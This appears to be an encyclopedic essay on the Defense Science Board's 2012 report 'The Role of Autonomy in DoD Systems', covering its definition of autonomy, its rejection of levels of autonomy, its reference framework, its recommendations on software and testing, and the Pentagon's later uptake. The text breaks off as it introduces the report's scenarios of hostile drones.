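# The Defense Science Board's 2012 report "The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems"

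## The 2012 report and its definition of autonomy

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) is a study of why the US Department of Defense (DoD) was making too little use of autonomy in its unmanned aircraft, ground robots, boats, submersibles and spacecraft. The Board is a federal advisory committee of outside experts who advise the Secretary of Defense. In *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems*, Zenko credited it with a leading part in advice on new military technology since the late 1950s. The Board's reports are not policy, and it states at the front of this one that the conclusions do not necessarily represent the department's official position.

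A task force of the Board reached two main conclusions. The first was that the armed services were inconsistent in their use of proven autonomous functions: automated take-off and landing, navigation between preset points, path planning, and automatic return to base when the radio link fails. The second was that a misunderstanding of autonomy was part of the reason. The task force wrote that the word called up images of computers "making independent decisions and taking uncontrolled action". Both the press and some military leaders had these images in mind, and in some cases the resulting worries were holding back adoption. The task force therefore set out to define autonomy, and most of what is distinctive in the report depends on whether its definition is sound.

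### How the report came about

The Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, the official in charge of buying weapons, commissioned the study on 29 March 2010. The terms of reference strongly suggest that the panel was expected to recommend more autonomy. In them, the Under Secretary wrote of "unprecedented, perhaps unimagined, degrees of autonomy", asked the panel to find opportunities for "more aggressive application" of it, and suggested "failures of imagination" as one barrier to look for. None of the panel's nine tasks concerned the law or ethics of weapons. The panel went on to find that autonomy was underused. That finding may be right, but nobody had asked the panel whether the military should want more autonomy.

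Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, and James Shields of the non-profit engineering firm Charles Stark Draper Laboratory chaired the task force. Its ten other members included academics such as David Woods of Ohio State University, three retired generals and admirals, and employees of Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems, all of which sell to the Pentagon. Six manufacturers also briefed the panel. No title on the list of briefings mentions law or ethics. The companies stood to gain from larger orders, but the panel also urged the government to take ownership of autonomy software that contractors then controlled, which was not obviously in the companies' interest.

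The panel stopped gathering information in October 2011. Murphy and Shields (2012) presented the study in slides dated June 2012, titled *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*, and the Board forwarded the final report on 19 July. In a trade-site article of 6 September, *Defense Science Boards Urges Greater Autonomy for Military Unmanned Systems*, Rees (2012) described the report as "released last week", which puts its public release around the end of August.

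The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were winding down as the panel wrote. Commanders there had wanted drones that could watch a road for hours and robots that could deal with roadside bombs, and the services had sent prototypes that were still in development. No unmanned autonomous system had completed formal operational testing before it reached the field. Spare parts ran short, and troops often first learned to use a system in combat. They also found new uses for the systems they had. The military armed the Predator, originally a surveillance drone, so that one aircraft could both find a target and strike it. But troops who used a machine beyond its intended purpose needed extra people to work around its limits, and the Air Force came to describe the staffing of its unmanned aircraft as its most critical personnel problem. The co-chairs had such experiences in mind when they wrote that operators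 lacked trust in these systems.

### The definition and the argument behind it

The Defense Science Board's task force defined autonomy as "a capability (or a set of capabilities)" that lets a system carry out a given action automatically or govern itself within "programmed boundaries". The definition applies to individual actions rather than whole vehicles, so a drone can land autonomously while a person steers its camera. It is also broad, since an action need only be automatic to qualify. Later in the report, the task force gave a shorter working rule: "a capability that is delegated to the machine is considered autonomous." This rule brings people into the definition, because someone has to delegate the capability.

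The argument that goes with the definition has five steps:

1. A program or robot can act only on the information it has, in the time it has for computing, and with the algorithms it runs.
2. Designers set those limits, and so they fix how independent an unmanned vehicle can be.
3. People supervise every autonomous system at some level.
4. No system is therefore fully autonomous, "just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers, sailors, airmen or Marines".
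5. Engineers should therefore design autonomy as a collaboration between people and machines.

The opening step comes from Herbert Simon, the economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, who called it bounded rationality. Simon was originally describing people, who decide with partial knowledge and limited time and settle for an option that is good enough. Because the principle applies to every reasoner, it can do little to reassure a nervous commander. A chess player with one minute left on the clock reasons under all of these limits and may still play a move that nobody expected.

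The claim that designers set the limits is stronger and harder to defend. Designers choose the algorithm and the processor, but they do not choose what the sensors will pick up over a battlefield. The task force also urged wider use of machine learning, in which a system learns its rules from data, partly because such a system can adapt to new surroundings from experience. Engineers decide how the system learns, but much of what it learns depends on its data and experience.

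### Four cases

The task force noted that, in engineering, the word "autonomy" first applied to the fly-ball governor of a steam engine. Two weighted balls spin with the engine. When the engine runs too fast, the balls swing outward and a linkage closes the steam valve. When it slows, they drop and the valve opens again. The governor holds the speed its builder chose without an operator at the valve. Because it acts automatically within designed limits, it counts as autonomous, as does a thermostat.

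An optimal planner is a more modern case. It is software that works out a sequence of actions leading from the present state to a desired one. It minimizes a quantity such as the length of the mission while staying within fixed limits such as a vehicle's top speed. By 2012 such programs could handle plans with thousands of actions. They plan better than people do, but the task force observed that people do not perceive them as taking initiative.

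When a part fails, a fault-management system reroutes signals or switches to a different method of control on its own, though its fix may not be the best available. In one example from the report, a scaled-down F-18 adapted to the loss of a wing in a program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

The task force used the planner and the fault manager to argue that neither optimal results nor initiative separates autonomous software from software that is merely "smart". In its view, both programs count as autonomous because people have delegated a job to them. This position is coherent and useful to engineers, who write similar code whether it moves a rudder or sorts images. But the definition is very wide. It covers both a landing aid and a weapon that picks its own targets, and provides no way to distinguish them.

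A "taskable agent" is harder to reconcile with the report's account of autonomy. The task force contrasted it with "remote presence", in which a person sees and acts through the machine in real time. With a taskable agent, a person hands over the whole mission, turns to other work and waits for the machine to come back. The task force gave the example of covert surveillance, in which a vehicle might work independently "for days or weeks". A vehicle that has to stay hidden may also have to keep radio silence, which would prevent anyone from correcting it. A person can then supervise it only by setting instructions and limits before it departs and reviewing what it brings back. The task force largely accepted this. It asked for ways to confirm that the person had communicated the intent completely, and it called trust a major factor in whether people would adopt such agents.

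### Supervision and prediction

If that counts as supervision "at some level", almost every machine is supervised. Even a minefield qualifies, since someone laid it and someone may one day clear it, and the task force listed "self-healing" minefields among its examples of multi-robot systems. A commander therefore learns nothing about a particular machine from being told that it is supervised in this sense. Nor will a commander who fears that a machine will act on its own find much comfort in hearing that it is no more autonomous than a Marine. Soldiers answer to their superiors, but they also make independent decisions, some of them bad, which is one reason armies have courts martial.

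Formal supervision can also fail in practice. The task force described an "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which an operator who is busy with another task must suddenly identify and fix a fault. The more absorbed the operator is in the other task, the worse the response. One DARPA program had shown that a single person could control four aircraft under normal conditions, but it had not explored what happens when a vehicle suffers a serious failure or the situation suddenly changes.

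Designed limits also don't make behavior predictable. In some swarms, each robot follows a few simple rules with no information about the others, much as ants do, and useful group behavior emerges from their combined actions. Although the designers write every rule, the Defense Science Board's task force reported that there were "currently no tools to predict" whether the desired behavior would emerge, or what would happen if the surroundings changed radically. It wrote that any prediction of how autonomous systems in general would behave would always carry some uncertainty.

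Limits on outcomes, such as where a vehicle may fly or whether it carries a weapon, are useful even if they don't predict what a machine will do, because they rule out some of what it could do. This is the best argument for the report's emphasis on boundaries. But it doesn't apply to Simon's limits on information, time and algorithms. A machine with poor information and little time is tightly limited, and those limits make it more dangerous.

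The advice to design for collaboration holds whether or not a fully autonomous system is possible, because it rests on experience in the field. Small drones, for instance, often took two soldiers, one to fly and one to watch raw video, possibly for hours. The task force argued that, with existing software, one part-time operator could look after several aircraft. The soldier would name a type of object and an area to search. The software would plan a flight path based on the terrain and the camera's field of view, and alert the soldier when it found a likely match. Whether this works depends on how well the soldier can instruct the software and check its results. The same concern with collaboration led the task force to reject "levels of autonomy", the scales that ranked systems from full human control to full machine control.

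### Operational morality

The task force's account of autonomy explains why it criticized robot ethics, by which it meant the debate over whether machines could make moral decisions. It cited the roboticist Ronald Arkin's book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* for this debate. It called the debate "theoretically interesting" but said it had done harm. In the task force's view, discussing whether a robot can reason about right and wrong implies that robots have far more initiative than they do, which breeds distrust and draws attention away from the duties of people.

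The task force used the term "operational morality" for the professional ethics of designing, deploying and handling robots. On this view, if a drone strikes the wrong truck, people should ask who wrote the rules of engagement, who tested the system and who sent it out. The task force complained that many companies and program managers appeared to treat autonomy as exempt from such responsibilities. It also rejected unpredictability as an excuse, because designers know that disturbances will happen and have to build for them, even if they can't foresee a particular one.

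Heather Roff, who writes on the ethics of war, accused the Pentagon in HuffPost of trying to "side-step questions of morality and responsibility" by redefining autonomy. She also noted that it did not appear to endorse "ethical governors", rules inside a weapon that would prohibit it from, for example, targeting a civilian. The charge of evasion is partly unfair, because the report was an outside panel's advice, not the department's position, and operational morality explicitly places responsibility on people. Her point about ethical governors is stronger. A rule that blocks fire on civilians does not require a machine that reflects on morality. It could be a designed limit of the sort the task force favored, so the panel had less reason than it thought to dismiss the subject.

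Another weakness is that the task force named duties without saying who holds them, although many people handle a military drone. It knew of the difficulty, since it listed the shifting of "risk (or blame)" from one unit to another as a warning sign of poor design. But in describing taskable agents, it also wrote that the machine has "sole responsibility for the mission", a way of talking that operational morality ought to rule out.

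A deeper criticism comes from *Human–machine autonomies* (2016), by Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, and Jutta Weber. Like the task force, they looked beyond the machine itself, but they did so to strengthen the case against automating weapons. They reasoned that killing in war can be lawful only if it is possible to distinguish combatants from non-combatants, and they objected to weapons that identify targets and open fire in ways that "preclude deliberative human intervention". Suchman's *Intervening in the 'rise' of the lethal autonomous weapon* gives their shared conclusion that people urgently need to put human deliberation back into decisions about life and death, precisely because human action is now so hard to separate from technology. By that standard, it is not enough for a weapon to belong to a human-machine system. Someone in that system must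 deliberate before the weapon kills, and supervision "at some level" does not guarantee this.

The disagreement extends to the meaning of "autonomy" itself. Suchman (2016), in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a briefing paper for a UN meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, took autonomy to mean "self-directed action", whether by humans, machines or both together. The task force's definition plainly includes a steam-engine governor, but it is doubtful that a governor directs itself in Suchman's sense.

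The best defense of the task force's definition is that it was written for engineers and did not need to draw moral lines. It had to cover landing software, video sorting and vehicle diagnostics, and governments can restrict weapons with a separate rule. The task force stated such a rule itself when it called a "human in the loop" essential for critical decisions such as weapons release. This is a fair defense of the definition but a weaker one of the report, because the remark about weapons release comes in a passage on saving staff and is not among the main recommendations. The definition also gives no reason to treat releasing a weapon differently from lowering the landing gear. Suchman and Weber base that difference on the legal duty to tell combatants from civilians.

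### Reception

Most of the early coverage accepted the task force's view that autonomy was misunderstood. The Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012) assured readers that the Board was not calling for the immediate development of Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films, and repeated the statement that humans supervise all such systems. Erwin's column *Expert advice to Pentagon*, subtitled "do not fear the robots", reported the panel's view that timidity and misconceptions were hindering progress. The reporter Spencer Ackerman focused more on trust and on how hastily the Pentagon had sent the machines to war. Goldsmith's *Defense Science Board on Autonomous Systems* (2012) reproduced much of Ackerman's story, including the observation that war is "not always the best place to beta-test", for Lawfare's legal readership.

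The Pentagon kept using the definition after news coverage of the report faded. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing to an industry conference on the department's research plans, gave the definition near the start but changed the Board's "programmed" boundaries to "specified" ones. The change may not have been deliberate, but the new word suits a learning system better, since engineers can specify limits on behavior that they did not program.

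## Why the report rejected levels of autonomy, and what it proposed instead

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, and William Verplank set out a scale of ten steps for how a person and a computer can share a decision. Engineers have reworded it many times since. In the version they most often reproduce, some of the steps are:

- Step 1: the person decides and acts without help from the computer.
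- Step 4: the computer suggests one course of action.
- Step 5: the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
- Step 6: the computer gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then carries it out.
- Step 10: the computer decides and acts on its own and ignores the person.

Neighboring steps can differ greatly in practice. If the operator is distracted, the machine does nothing at step 5 but goes ahead at step 6. The scale does not rank machines by sophistication. A thermostat turns on the heating without human approval, so it belongs near the top. Software that finds tanks in aerial photographs and waits for an analyst to confirm them belongs in the middle, though it is far harder to build than a thermostat.

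### From a scale to a roadmap

The Defense Science Board's task force found that the armed services had turned scales of autonomy levels into development plans. Planners listed the computer functions a vehicle would need to reach a given level and treated those functions as milestones. Most of these efforts appeared to rely on popular versions of Sheridan's early work for NASA. The services, and even groups within one service, were also spending heavily on competing definitions of autonomy. The task force recommended that the Pentagon stop using levels of autonomy.

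The report argued that Sheridan's levels describe how a person and a machine are interacting at a given moment in a mission. The roadmaps treated them as stages of development, each harder to reach than the last. Sheridan has since said much the same, and Canellas and Haga (2020), writing about automated cars, quote his explanation that he never intended the levels as "a prescription for designing automation". He gave the US road safety regulator's categories for automated vehicles as a key example of levels that do not suit their context.

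A single level of autonomy also cannot describe a vehicle that does many things at once. A drone may hold its course unaided, suggest targets for its operator to confirm, and leave the release of a weapon entirely to the operator. These three functions are at different levels, and the levels may change when the weather worsens or a sensor fails.

The task force also blamed levels of autonomy for poor designs. Engineers who work toward a level concentrate on what the computer can do and neglect other functions the mission depends on, such as displays that let an operator confirm the machine is still pursuing the right priorities. The military then has to fill the gaps with extra people. The resulting systems are also hard for troops to adapt to new missions and brittle, meaning they fail suddenly in conditions their designers did not foresee.

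The evidence for this causal claim is thin. In arguing against levels, the task force named no roadmap and traced no particular failure to one. Its description of how the services rushed unfinished systems to Iraq and Afghanistan also offered another explanation. Drones designed without any scale of autonomy might have needed just as many extra people. The task force also did not entirely avoid ranking systems itself. In discussing satellites, it wrote of degrees of autonomy "ranging from limited to full autonomy", although it held that no system is fully autonomous.

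### The dispute over levels

Researchers in human factors, who study how people work with machines, were already divided over levels of autonomy. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues observed that the main methods for making machines better teammates all relied on levels to judge the machine and divide the work. They proposed "coactive design", which starts from how people and machines depend on each other.

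The argument peaked in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. David Kaber, an engineer who had helped develop a well-known set of levels, conceded that experiments on such levels gave inconsistent results. He wanted researchers to refine the levels anyway, because they were handy and designers had nothing better. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, replied that after some 65 years of imprecise predictions, the concept itself was probably at fault.

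Much of Jamieson and Skraaning's reply concerned a 2014 analysis of 18 experiments by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, which had found that more automation generally helped people in routine work but left them worse at coping when the automation failed. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone other than students. They combined those four with their own study of licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator. Routine performance showed no relation to the degree of automation in three of the five studies, fell with more automation in one, and rose in the other.

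Five small studies can't show that levels predict nothing, since an experiment with few participants can easily miss a real effect. The comparison also provides little evidence about the danger that most concerned the task force, because only one of the five studies, with air traffic controllers, reported how well people did after they had to take over by hand. Still, anyone who applies the theory to pilots or soldiers is relying mainly on experiments with students.

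Airlines' experience supports the task force more directly. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 report in which a working group for US aviation authorities found that several airlines had begun with rigid levels of automation. But pilots can select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions independently. The airlines concluded that the simple hierarchy did not exist, and they let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop of oil-drilling engineers, a speaker whose group had spent five or six meetings reviewing levels asked whether anyone found them useful, and nobody said yes.

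The task force's objections barely apply, however, to how some defenders of levels use them. Before the report appeared, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommended that Army command systems for controlling many robotic vehicles use a high level of automation for gathering and analyzing information, with the level for decision-making set separately. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that researchers could answer some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others. Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, treats the level as one of several design choices, which engineers make separately for each function and can vary over time.

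The two camps have since moved closer together. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) suggested using the original levels at the concept stage, to work out who could do what, and coactive design later in detailed design and testing. He also reported the harsher view of Mary Cummings, a specialist in human-machine systems, that levels are useful only for classifying systems. More recently, in *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn and colleagues combined levels with diagrams of team roles to give designers a shared language.

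The task force was therefore right to tell the Pentagon to stop assigning levels to whole vehicles. Sheridan and the airlines' experience both support this advice. Its advice to abandon levels altogether is harder to defend, because engineers can set a level for each function instead. A drone can then be at several levels at once, and people can avoid mistaking the levels for milestones.

### Command ranks and mission phases

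The Defense Science Board's task force proposed a "reference framework" in place of levels of autonomy, and called it a candidate for the Pentagon to refine. Program managers would use it to examine a design by rank of command, phase of the mission, and the trade-offs the design makes.

The task force distinguished three ranks, or "cognitive echelons". At the vehicle echelon, a pilot and a sensor operator control movement, cameras and communications. At the section echelon, a team leader plans the mission, changes the plan when necessary and coordinates several vehicles. At the mission echelon, a commander and staff assess the whole situation and assign resources. Designers would state whether a person, a computer or both together perform each function at each echelon.

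Unlike a scale for vehicles, this exercise can reveal uses for autonomy outside the vehicle, such as planning. The task force found that the military had put autonomy mostly into steering vehicles and pointing their sensors. Commanders' staffs often still matched dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand, a job well suited to planning software.

The task force then divided a mission into initiation, implementation and termination:

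- During initiation, software can plan routes, prepare for contingencies and handle takeoff. People can also specify what they are delegating and within what bounds.
- During implementation, software can follow the route, watch for failed actions and revise any part of the plan that events have made obsolete.
- During termination, it can sort the data it has collected, fly the vehicle home and land it.

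Most work on autonomy up to 2012 had focused on the uneventful parts of missions, such as flying between planned points. The task force expected people and computers to trade roles during a mission, so a design would have to cover those changes of role too.

Together, the ranks and phases form a grid in which engineers can record who does what. But the task force provided no standard terms for the ways a person and a computer can share a function. Sheridan's steps would be useful here because an engineer could write one in each cell, and a commander could then see whether the machine waits for approval or acts unless someone vetoes it in time.

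### The five trade spaces

The rest of the framework consists of five "trade spaces", pairs of aims that a design must balance. The task force compared autonomy to a balloon. Autonomy can expand what a system does, but neglecting any trade space can limit the expansion or burst the balloon.

| Trade space | Aims to balance | Benefit | Signs of imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Optimal performance and resilience | More precise results in well-understood situations | Occasional surprising breakdowns; more staff or training than promised; creeping costs of complexity |
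| Plans | Efficiency and thoroughness | Balanced use of computing resources | Missed early signs of trouble; a plan that no longer fits; improvised changes that overlook important constraints |
| Impact | Centralized and distributed action | Actions tailored to the right echelon | High coordination costs; too much or too little trust in distributed vehicles; unnoticed side effects; micromanagement |
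| Perspectives | Local and global views | A balance between the area covered and the detail seen | Data overload; slow decisions; difficulty in finding important events |
| Responsibility | Short-term and long-term goals | Trust, through managing risk to suit goals and priorities | Avoidable friendly-fire casualties; failures put down to "human error"; mistrust or overtrust; units that shift risk or blame |

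The task force swapped the descriptions of impact and perspectives in a short list in the same chapter, but its table and detailed discussion are consistent.

The reasoning behind fitness is that an algorithm is optimal only for situations its designers have modeled. The more closely they tailor it to those situations, the worse it may do in others. Plans involve a similar risk. A route planner that saves time by assuming a road is open may keep sending trucks down it after a bridge has fallen.

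Impact concerns where decisions are made. A stealthy aircraft may have to make more decisions on board, but a commander with many such aircraft can lose track of what they are doing. Perspectives concern what people can see. A close view of one street, for example, leaves out the rest of the city. Responsibility is the vaguest of the five. The task force thought that giving a machine the right duties would free people to think about the mission instead of managing the vehicle.

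The trade spaces almost certainly come from *Beyond Simon's Slice* (2011), an article by Robert Hoffman, a co-author of *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, and David Woods, a member of the task force. The article identified five trade-offs that limit every "macrocognitive work system", meaning people and intelligent machines that work together to make sense of events, revise plans and coordinate. Woods extended the same five to all human adaptive systems in *How Human Adaptive Systems Balance Fundamental Trade-offs* (2013), which drew partly on research into how organizations stay safe under pressure to be "faster, better, cheaper".

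The task force took the trade-offs from a general theory of work rather than from data on drones. It also overlooked the fact that designers have to sacrifice resilience for performance only when a design is already so good that they can't improve one without harming the other. Many systems in the field were probably far from that point. The task force itself reported that automatic takeoff and landing made drones safer and could also make them cheaper to operate.

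### The Predator's hidden staff

The Defense Science Board's task force used the Predator to show what happens when designers ignore these trade-offs. The military had expected to fly about 20 "orbits", round-the-clock patrols that aircraft keep up in relays to find and track targets, but demand rose to 85. It became common for 170 people to support a single orbit, and at that rate all 85 would have needed 14,450 people. The task force treated this as a problem of fitness, in which decision makers had pushed a new capability to its limits and left little slack for surprises.

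Data from the Predator caused a problem of perspectives. The military needed 30% more analysts to sort through the data, yet only 5% of it reached soldiers on foot. Under responsibility, the task force wrote that 30% of the Predator's operating costs "could be reduced" if the aircraft took off and landed by itself. This seems to mean that 30% of the costs were open to savings, but the task force did not say how large the savings would be.

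These figures show how many people an "unmanned" aircraft can require, but they are weaker evidence for the trade spaces. The task force gave no sources for them. It also did not say how many people a patrol needed before demand rose, so readers cannot tell how many of the 170 were there because of poor design. A fourfold rise in demand may mean that the drone was useful. The 5% figure is also ambiguous, because even a perfect filter would discard hours of video of an empty road. Staffing costs also depend on policy. The Air Force took ten months to train a Predator crew member, while the Army took three for the same position.

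### The air traffic controller fallacy

Costs like these made it attractive to put one person in charge of several aircraft, since most unmanned systems needed at least two people each. Proponents argued that one operator could handle many drones once they flew themselves well enough, just as an air traffic controller safely handles many aircraft.

The task force called this reasoning a fallacy, one that its co-chair Robin Murphy and a colleague had described in 2010. An air traffic controller doesn't have to fly an airliner that gets into difficulty, because there is a pilot on board. A drone has no pilot on board, so its operator must stop watching "dots on a screen" and take direct control, while the other drones still need supervision. The drone in difficulty may also be damaged in ways the operator doesn't yet understand.

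This is the "out-of-the-loop" problem in an acute form, and better automation can make it worse. In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, described an "automation conundrum" in which people become less aware of what is happening, and less able to take over, as the system they oversee becomes more automated and more reliable. The US Air Force study *Autonomous Horizons* listed the same loss of performance and added that decision aids can slow people down, often without making their decisions as accurate as intended.

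The fallacy is also a problem for the task force's proposal that a single part-time operator look after several small drones. Such an operator would be about as far out of the loop as a supervisor can be. The proposal makes sense only if a failing drone can do something safe without help, such as land or return to base, or if losing it matters little. The task force came close to saying this when it wrote that the right number of people per machine depends partly on the consequences of failure.

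### No measure of brittleness

To apply the framework, a program manager needs to know how brittle a design is. The Defense Science Board's task force wrote that balancing fitness requires "a formal measure of brittleness", but did not supply one. In their slides, Murphy and Shields also said that the Pentagon still had to create methods for quantifying trade-offs, coordination costs and resilience.

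Brittleness is hard to measure because it concerns conditions that nobody foresaw, which testers can't list in advance. They could instead move conditions step by step away from the designers' assumptions and record how performance changes. A gradual decline would suggest resilience, and a sudden collapse would suggest brittleness. The result would still depend on which conditions the testers thought to vary.

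Without a measure, engineers cannot settle a disagreement over whether a design is efficient or brittle. The task force hoped that surprising breakdowns, unplanned staffing needs and friendly-fire casualties would serve as early warning signs, but these mostly come to light after troops have begun to use a system, when it is expensive to change.

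## The report's recommendations and its scenarios of hostile drones

The Defense Science Board's task force blamed the slow spread of autonomy on obstacles inside the Pentagon and named the offices that could remove them. Besides the reference framework, it recommended five main changes.

| Obstacle | Recommendation | Office addressed |
|---|---|---|
| The services did not coordinate their research | A joint program in six technologies: perception, planning, learning, human-robot interaction, natural language understanding, and coordination among machines | Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, with the services |
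| Purchasing milestones centered on hardware, and contractors controlled the software | Separate purchase of autonomy software, which the government would own and other developers could modify | Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics; the services |
| Testers relied on scripted trials | Research into new test methods, probably followed by better test ranges | The same Under Secretary |
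| Operators did not trust machines they had often first met in combat | Training that builds trust; a place for autonomy in war games and officers' education | The services |
| Troops used machines in ways the designers had not foreseen | One channel for operators' reports across all the services, with the lessons feeding into new designs | The services and the Joint Staff |

The task force wanted research to start from real military problems. Researchers studying teams of robots, for instance, had few compelling applications to work toward, and they relied on simulations because capable robots and field trials were so expensive. The task force proposed that academics, engineers and military operators meet regularly on site to work on problems drawn from recent combat. It also urged the Pentagon to recruit experts in AI and software and to retain them by offering suitable career paths.

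Training could begin before a machine existed, with a person operating a stand-in vehicle as if it were the finished system. Troops would practice with it and work out how much they wanted to delegate. The task force's recommendation on training mentioned only building trust, although the task force had listed overtrust as a sign of poor design. Building trust is an odd goal on its own, because troops should trust a machine only as far as it is reliable. Bornstein's Pentagon research briefing set a better goal, "calibrated trust", meaning confidence based on understanding what the machine does and why.

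### Buying the software separately

In a typical program, the contractor and the Pentagon focused on the vehicle and left the autonomy software until later. By then the designers had chosen the sensors, processors and radio links, which limit what the software can do. The contractor usually kept the software proprietary, so the military had to return to the same company for every improvement.

The task force proposed developing a vehicle's software in a separate program from the vehicle itself. The government would own the software, publish its interfaces and give it to the vehicle's manufacturer to install. Any company, laboratory or agency could then improve it. If a single contract had to cover both vehicle and software, the government should at least buy the source code and documentation. The task force also recommended that each military service start one open software project, preferably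 for a vehicle it already had.

One Navy project for underwater vehicles already worked this way, with the government owning the code and paying companies to develop it. Even when software is separated from the hardware, it still depends on it. If the published interface leaves out some of a sensor's data, a better program from another company still can't use that data. How well separation works therefore depends largely on who writes the interface and how often they revise it.

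### Why testing fails

Military testers traditionally check a system one requirement at a time. They set up a condition, measure the response over repeated trials and compare it with the specification. This works for landing gear, which must come down within a set time after the pilot moves a lever.

Comparing a system's behavior with a single expected result works badly for, say, an autonomous truck with orders to reach a village by noon. If the truck finds the road blocked, it might wait, turn back or cross a field, and more than one of these choices could be right. Repeating the trial may not help either. The truck's cameras never record exactly the same scene twice, so its choice can change even if the program contains nothing random.

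The number of possible combinations of conditions is another problem. Thirty conditions that can each be present or absent, such as fog, a flat tire or a lost satellite signal, produce more than a billion combinations. Bornstein called this "state-space explosion" and listed it among the hard problems of testing. When several machines work together, each one's decisions also change the conditions the others face.

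The Defense Science Board's task force wanted testers to ask whether a system achieved its mission by acceptable means. That test alone would be crude, since a truck that drives blindly through a junction will usually arrive safely. The task force therefore also wanted testers to predict the machine's decisions and record enough data to judge them afterward. Its model was Watson, the IBM computer that competed on *Jeopardy!* and displayed its confidence in each answer. Testers would need similar estimates of how far to rely on their own predictions.

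Safety rules on test ranges made autonomous vehicles harder to test. Range officers confined an unmanned vehicle to an area based on its scripted path. If the vehicle strayed from that path, they often aborted the trial, and in many cases a termination system damaged or destroyed the vehicle. But an autonomous vehicle is supposed to change its path when circumstances require, so the rules could end a trial just as it became informative.

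Some ranges had a more flexible method, mainly for long-range missiles. Their staff used detailed knowledge of how a missile moves and can fail to estimate the danger to the public, and allowed the missile more room if the risk was low. The task force found that nobody could model autonomous behavior accurately enough to do the same. Testers need a good model before they can allow free trials, but free trials are one of the best sources of data for that model. Simulation and gradually wider trials can slowly resolve this problem.

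### What the Pentagon took up

The report clearly influenced the Autonomy Community of Interest, a Pentagon group that coordinated research across the services. Bornstein, who led the group in 2015, began a briefing that year with the report's framework, its advice on separating software and its call for new test methods. The group divided its work into perception and reasoning, interaction with people, teams of machines, and testing, which almost exactly match the four priorities of the task force's research program. The report may not fully explain the match, since the Pentagon had posted a research roadmap for autonomy in November 2011, eight months before the report was finished.

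Testing apparently received only $9 million, or 6%, of the $149 million in the group's 2015 budget figures. The group had some promising ideas, such as software that monitors a machine as it runs and prevents bad decisions. It also sponsored a study of whether the Pentagon could license a learning machine for particular tasks, much as it qualifies a human operator, but planned no further work on the subject. One of the "enduring gaps" in the briefing was the lack of a way to assess the safety of systems that learn and change their behavior. Larry Schuette, who led the group after Bornstein, presented the same list of gaps in 2017.

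Schuette also showed the same slide stating that the Pentagon "should embrace" the reference framework. The framework was evidently still a recommendation five years after the report, and there is little sign that the Pentagon adopted it later. Machines in service also changed slowly. In 2014 Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that people still operated all of the Pentagon's unmanned systems remotely. The Board's second study found that people still operated many systems this way, according to C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016).

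The advice on software has fared much better, though it took more than a decade. The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are jet drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force calls its approach to their autonomy software "Mission Autonomy Sold Separately". Its February 2026 announcement, *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, describes flight tests of a government-owned architecture for this software. The tests ran Collins software on a General Atomics drone and Shield AI software on an Anduril drone. *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* (Smith, 2026) reports that an Anduril drone later switched from Shield AI's software to Anduril's own during a single flight.

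The production contracts follow the same approach. Mehta and Marrow (2026) reported in *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen* that General Atomics and Anduril would build the aircraft while Anduril, Shield AI and Collins continued to compete for the software. In *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*, Novelly (2026) counted six software competitors.

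This is close to what the task force wanted, but it had asked for the government to own the software itself, including the source code. The Air Force owns the architecture, which defines how software connects to an aircraft, and buys programs from companies. It can switch suppliers, but it may still need the original supplier to change a program it wants to keep.

The architecture also makes one part of testing easier. According to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's July 2026 announcement, *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, it separates mission software from safety-critical systems, so engineers can update the mission software without affecting an aircraft's airworthiness. Testers still have to find out whether new software chooses sensible actions in combat.

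They will do so with less independent scrutiny. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reported on staff cuts at the Pentagon's independent test office. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, found that because of such cuts, weapons were reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability. In August the Pentagon ended its public reports on weapons testing. It said that cuts to the office would save money, but critics quoted in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) warned of costly mistakes. The cuts are not specific to autonomous weapons, but these weapons were already among the hardest to test, and outsiders will now find it harder to learn whether the test methods have improved.

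Meanwhile, the Pentagon is giving autonomy a larger place in its organization. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) described a memo with deadlines for settling the plan.

### Four wars with an equal

The Defense Science Board's task force also considered how enemies might use drones. More than 50 countries had bought surveillance drones by 2012, and undergraduates around the world were building intelligent robots. But the task force found little evidence that the Pentagon was planning or war-gaming against hostile drones. It warned that these drones could become the next "knowable" capability surprise, a threat the United States could have foreseen but had not prepared for. China alarmed the task force most, although it admitted that there was almost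 no data on Chinese production and that any assessment was speculative.

Its first four scenarios involved an enemy state with forces similar to those of the United States:

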